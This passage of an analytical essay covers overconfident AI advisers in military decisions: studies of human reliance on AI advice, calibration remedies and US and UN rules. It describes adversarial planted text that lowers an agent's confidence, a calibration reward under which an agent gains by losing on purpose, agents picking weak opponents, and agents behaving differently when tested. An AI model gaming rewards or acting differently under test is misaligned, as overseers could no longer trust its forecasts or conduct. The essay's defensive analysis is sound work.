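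The study tested ways to lower confidence, so it doesn't show that an attacker could as easily provoke an agent into a reckless attack. An attacker could use the same search to find words that raise confidence, but confidence that is already near 100% can't rise much. The main models, Llama 3 8B and GPT-3.5, are also old. Even so, developers should test a confidence threshold with altered reports and planted text before relying on it. An agent could also compare its stated confidence with an estimate from a separate program that never reads the enemy's text.

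### How advisers should report the odds

Governments act on estimated probabilities. According to the journalist Bob Woodward, American intelligence judged in 2022 that Russia was 50% likely to use tactical nuclear weapons if Ukraine surrounded Russian troops in Kherson. Kwong and colleagues write that this estimate apparently led to a diplomatic campaign to warn Moscow. They also quote Antony Blinken, then secretary of state, who later called even a rise from 5% to 15% serious. An error of ten percentage points in an AI adviser's estimate could therefore change policy.

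An AI adviser's choice of which probabilities to report can also favor one side of a debate. In the Cuban missile crisis, hawks preferred whatever was most likely to get the Soviet missiles out of Cuba, even at a small risk of disaster, while doves preferred whatever made nuclear war least likely. Suppose an air strike has a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of leading to nuclear war, and a blockade has a 70% chance of success and a 1% chance of nuclear war. Reporting only the chances of success favors the air strike and leaves out the risk that matters most to the doves.

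Experiments on how people use AI advice have mostly involved simpler tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. After most answers, participants received a recommendation from an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answers. The instructions described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing.

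Participants followed the AI more often when they believed it was well tested, but the difference was only about 1.7 percentage points after Horowitz and Kahn controlled for other factors. Knowledge and experience of AI mattered more. The predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20% for people with the least, peaked at 25% for those with a little more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. A short introduction to AI could therefore make an official more likely to rely on it too much.

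Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Their analysis covered the easier rounds, in which participants could check the advice against a picture guide. Across all these trials, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9% of the time, and the public 9.0%. Counting only the trials in which the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were 8% and 18%.

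The study also reports that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and the public in 45.1%, which would make ignoring good advice a much bigger problem than following bad advice. But these figures are probably too high. The analysis covers about as many trials as should have included any AI advice, so it seems to count people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change.

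If half of the advice was right and cadets' first answers were right 77% of the time, as in their practice rounds, a rough estimate is that they ignored about half of the advice that could have corrected a mistake. The public's first answers were right only 52% of the time in practice, and the same calculation suggests that the public ignored about 80% of such advice. Cadets may therefore have been better than the public at accepting good advice, as well as at resisting bad advice. But they still appear to have ignored much of the good advice, so simply warning officers to distrust AI could do harm.

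People have died both when military crews relied on automated systems and when they overrode them. In 2003, two accidents involving the Patriot missile system's automated identification of aircraft killed three people. In 1988, the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after overriding a combat system that, according to Kahn and colleagues, had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian.

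Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was supposedly well tested and in 4.6% when it wasn't. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but they chose at random whether the advice was right, so the "well-tested" adviser was no more accurate than the other. Giving more weight to an adviser with better credentials helps only if the credentials are real, and would make officers' decisions worse if the adviser were an overconfident AI.

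Neither experiment tested the effect of a stated probability such as 90%, and recognising a wing shape is much easier than judging a war. Sun and colleagues' quiz, described earlier, is more relevant to the danger. Seeing a model's answer increased people's accuracy, but increased their confidence more. Suppose an official believes the chance of victory is 50%, and an adviser puts it at 80% when the evidence supports only 60%. If the official splits the difference, the result is 65%, which is above the 60% threshold for attacking in the opening dispute over a province. A calibrated adviser would have said 60%, and the official would have arrived at 55% and settled.

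An AI adviser should therefore report its record along with its estimate. For example, it could report an 80% chance of victory and add that it won 30 of the 50 earlier wargames it had rated at about 80%. It should also list the opponents in those wargames. If there is no relevant record, as in a nuclear crisis, a range of estimates from different models and experts would reflect the uncertainty better than a single number. Officials could also write down their own estimate before seeing the AI's, as participants in the aircraft experiments did with their answers. That would at least show how much the advice changed their estimate.

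An AI system that correctly identifies thousands of targets may still underestimate how long a war will last. Harper reports that the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, one of the officials who praised Maven's speed at the conference, also said there that the department had underestimated how long past wars would last.

### What developers can do

Several of the remedies described earlier worked in experiments, but none of those experiments involved a war. Rewarding accurate confidence during training and using past results to correct estimates both sharply reduced calibration error. However, the training mainly taught the agent which tasks were hard, and the corrections gave little help in choosing between tasks. Applying the threshold in software would have reduced the model's losses but not its overconfidence. Prompting a model to look for faults can lower its confidence without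 helping it identify its failures.

Rewarding calibration in a contest could also tempt an agent to lose on purpose, the loophole that Moore and Healy had to close. The risk depends on how much the forecasts count. Suppose training gives an agent 1 point for a win and nothing for a loss, then subtracts *w* times its Brier score. If its chance of winning is *p* and it reports this honestly, its expected reward is

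*p* − *w* *p*(1 − *p*).

An agent that loses on purpose and forecasts the loss gets a reward of zero. If the weight on forecasting, *w*, is 2 and the agent has a 30% chance of winning, trying to win and forecasting honestly has an expected reward of 0.3 − 0.42 = −0.12, so the agent does better by losing on purpose. With *w* = 1, the expected reward for an honest attempt is *p*², where *p* is the chance of winning. This is never below zero, so the agent has no reason to lose on purpose. A developer should therefore keep the weight on forecasting at or below the value of a win.

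Even then, an agent that chooses its own opponents may learn to prefer lopsided contests, since the penalty is greatest when the odds are even. Its calibration might improve mainly because it chooses weaker opponents. Assigning opponents at random during training would prevent this, and using a wide variety would make the agent's calibration depend less on any one opponent.

A separate program could store every forecast and outcome, then estimate the agent's chance of success from similar cases. Because the estimate would come from recorded results, the agent's own reasoning couldn't bias it. The program would need to record failures as well as successes, and include contests that the agent would have declined. It would still be of little use against a new kind of opponent, and should then report that it has too few cases to give an estimate.

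Developers also need to test calibration and restraint separately. Forced wars like those in the proposed experiment would measure calibration. To measure restraint, developers can tell the agent its real odds and see when it attacks. If the agent gains 1 from success and loses 4 from failure, it should not attack at a 60% chance of success. Some actions should be forbidden whatever the odds, so the test should include cases in which a forbidden attack is certain to succeed.

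Better calibration may make an agent more dangerous if it fails the restraint test, because it can then predict which harmful plans will work. An agent that passes only the restraint test may follow its rules perfectly and still attack when it shouldn't, because it estimates its chance of success at 90% when it is 50%. Passing both tests in a laboratory is still limited evidence, since the agent may behave differently when a situation looks like a test.

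### What the rules require

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in the use of autonomous weapons. The phrase has lacked a clear definition, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Tan (2026) points out in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* that there is also no agreement on what counts as an autonomous weapon.

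In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft defence bill with more detailed rules. It would require that people be able to supervise a system, intervene and shut it down, and that the system keep records of how it selected targets. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of these technologies. The bill was not yet law in mid-October, when *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the committee's text with the version that the full House had passed.

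The draft would make the Pentagon's testing office ensure that systems work as expected in realistic conditions against "adaptive adversaries". This would be a good chance to test an agent's confidence against opponents that try to exploit it. But in its account of the draft, the Arms Control Association mentions no requirement to check whether a system's stated probabilities are accurate. According to the Association, the Pentagon's budget request would also cut the testing office's funding by two thirds. A separate provision would create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. That would help investigators find dangerous patterns, but a database of failures alone can't show how often outcomes given an 80% probability actually happened.

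The draft would ban the use of AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. It would not ban AI from choosing nuclear targets, but a separate bill by Senator Kirsten Gillibrand would. Neither restriction would stop an overconfident AI adviser from encouraging a conventional war, in which a human leader could later have to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

International texts focus on the people who use AI. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, calls for training that helps personnel understand a system's limits and avoid relying on it too much. A provisional May 2025 text from a United Nations group on autonomous weapons also calls for measures against overreliance. The provisions that Kahn and colleagues quote from the two documents don't mention testing an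 AI's stated confidence, but training people to trust a system the right amount requires knowing how often it is right.

Any treaty that limited overconfident or aggressive agents would also be hard to verify. Inspectors under a Cold War missile treaty could distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the outwardly identical SS-25 by measuring neutrons from the warheads. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that no comparable method exists for detecting harmful behaviour in an AI system before it occurs. Even a government that trained its agents to be accurate and restrained could have no reliable way to prove it to a rival.
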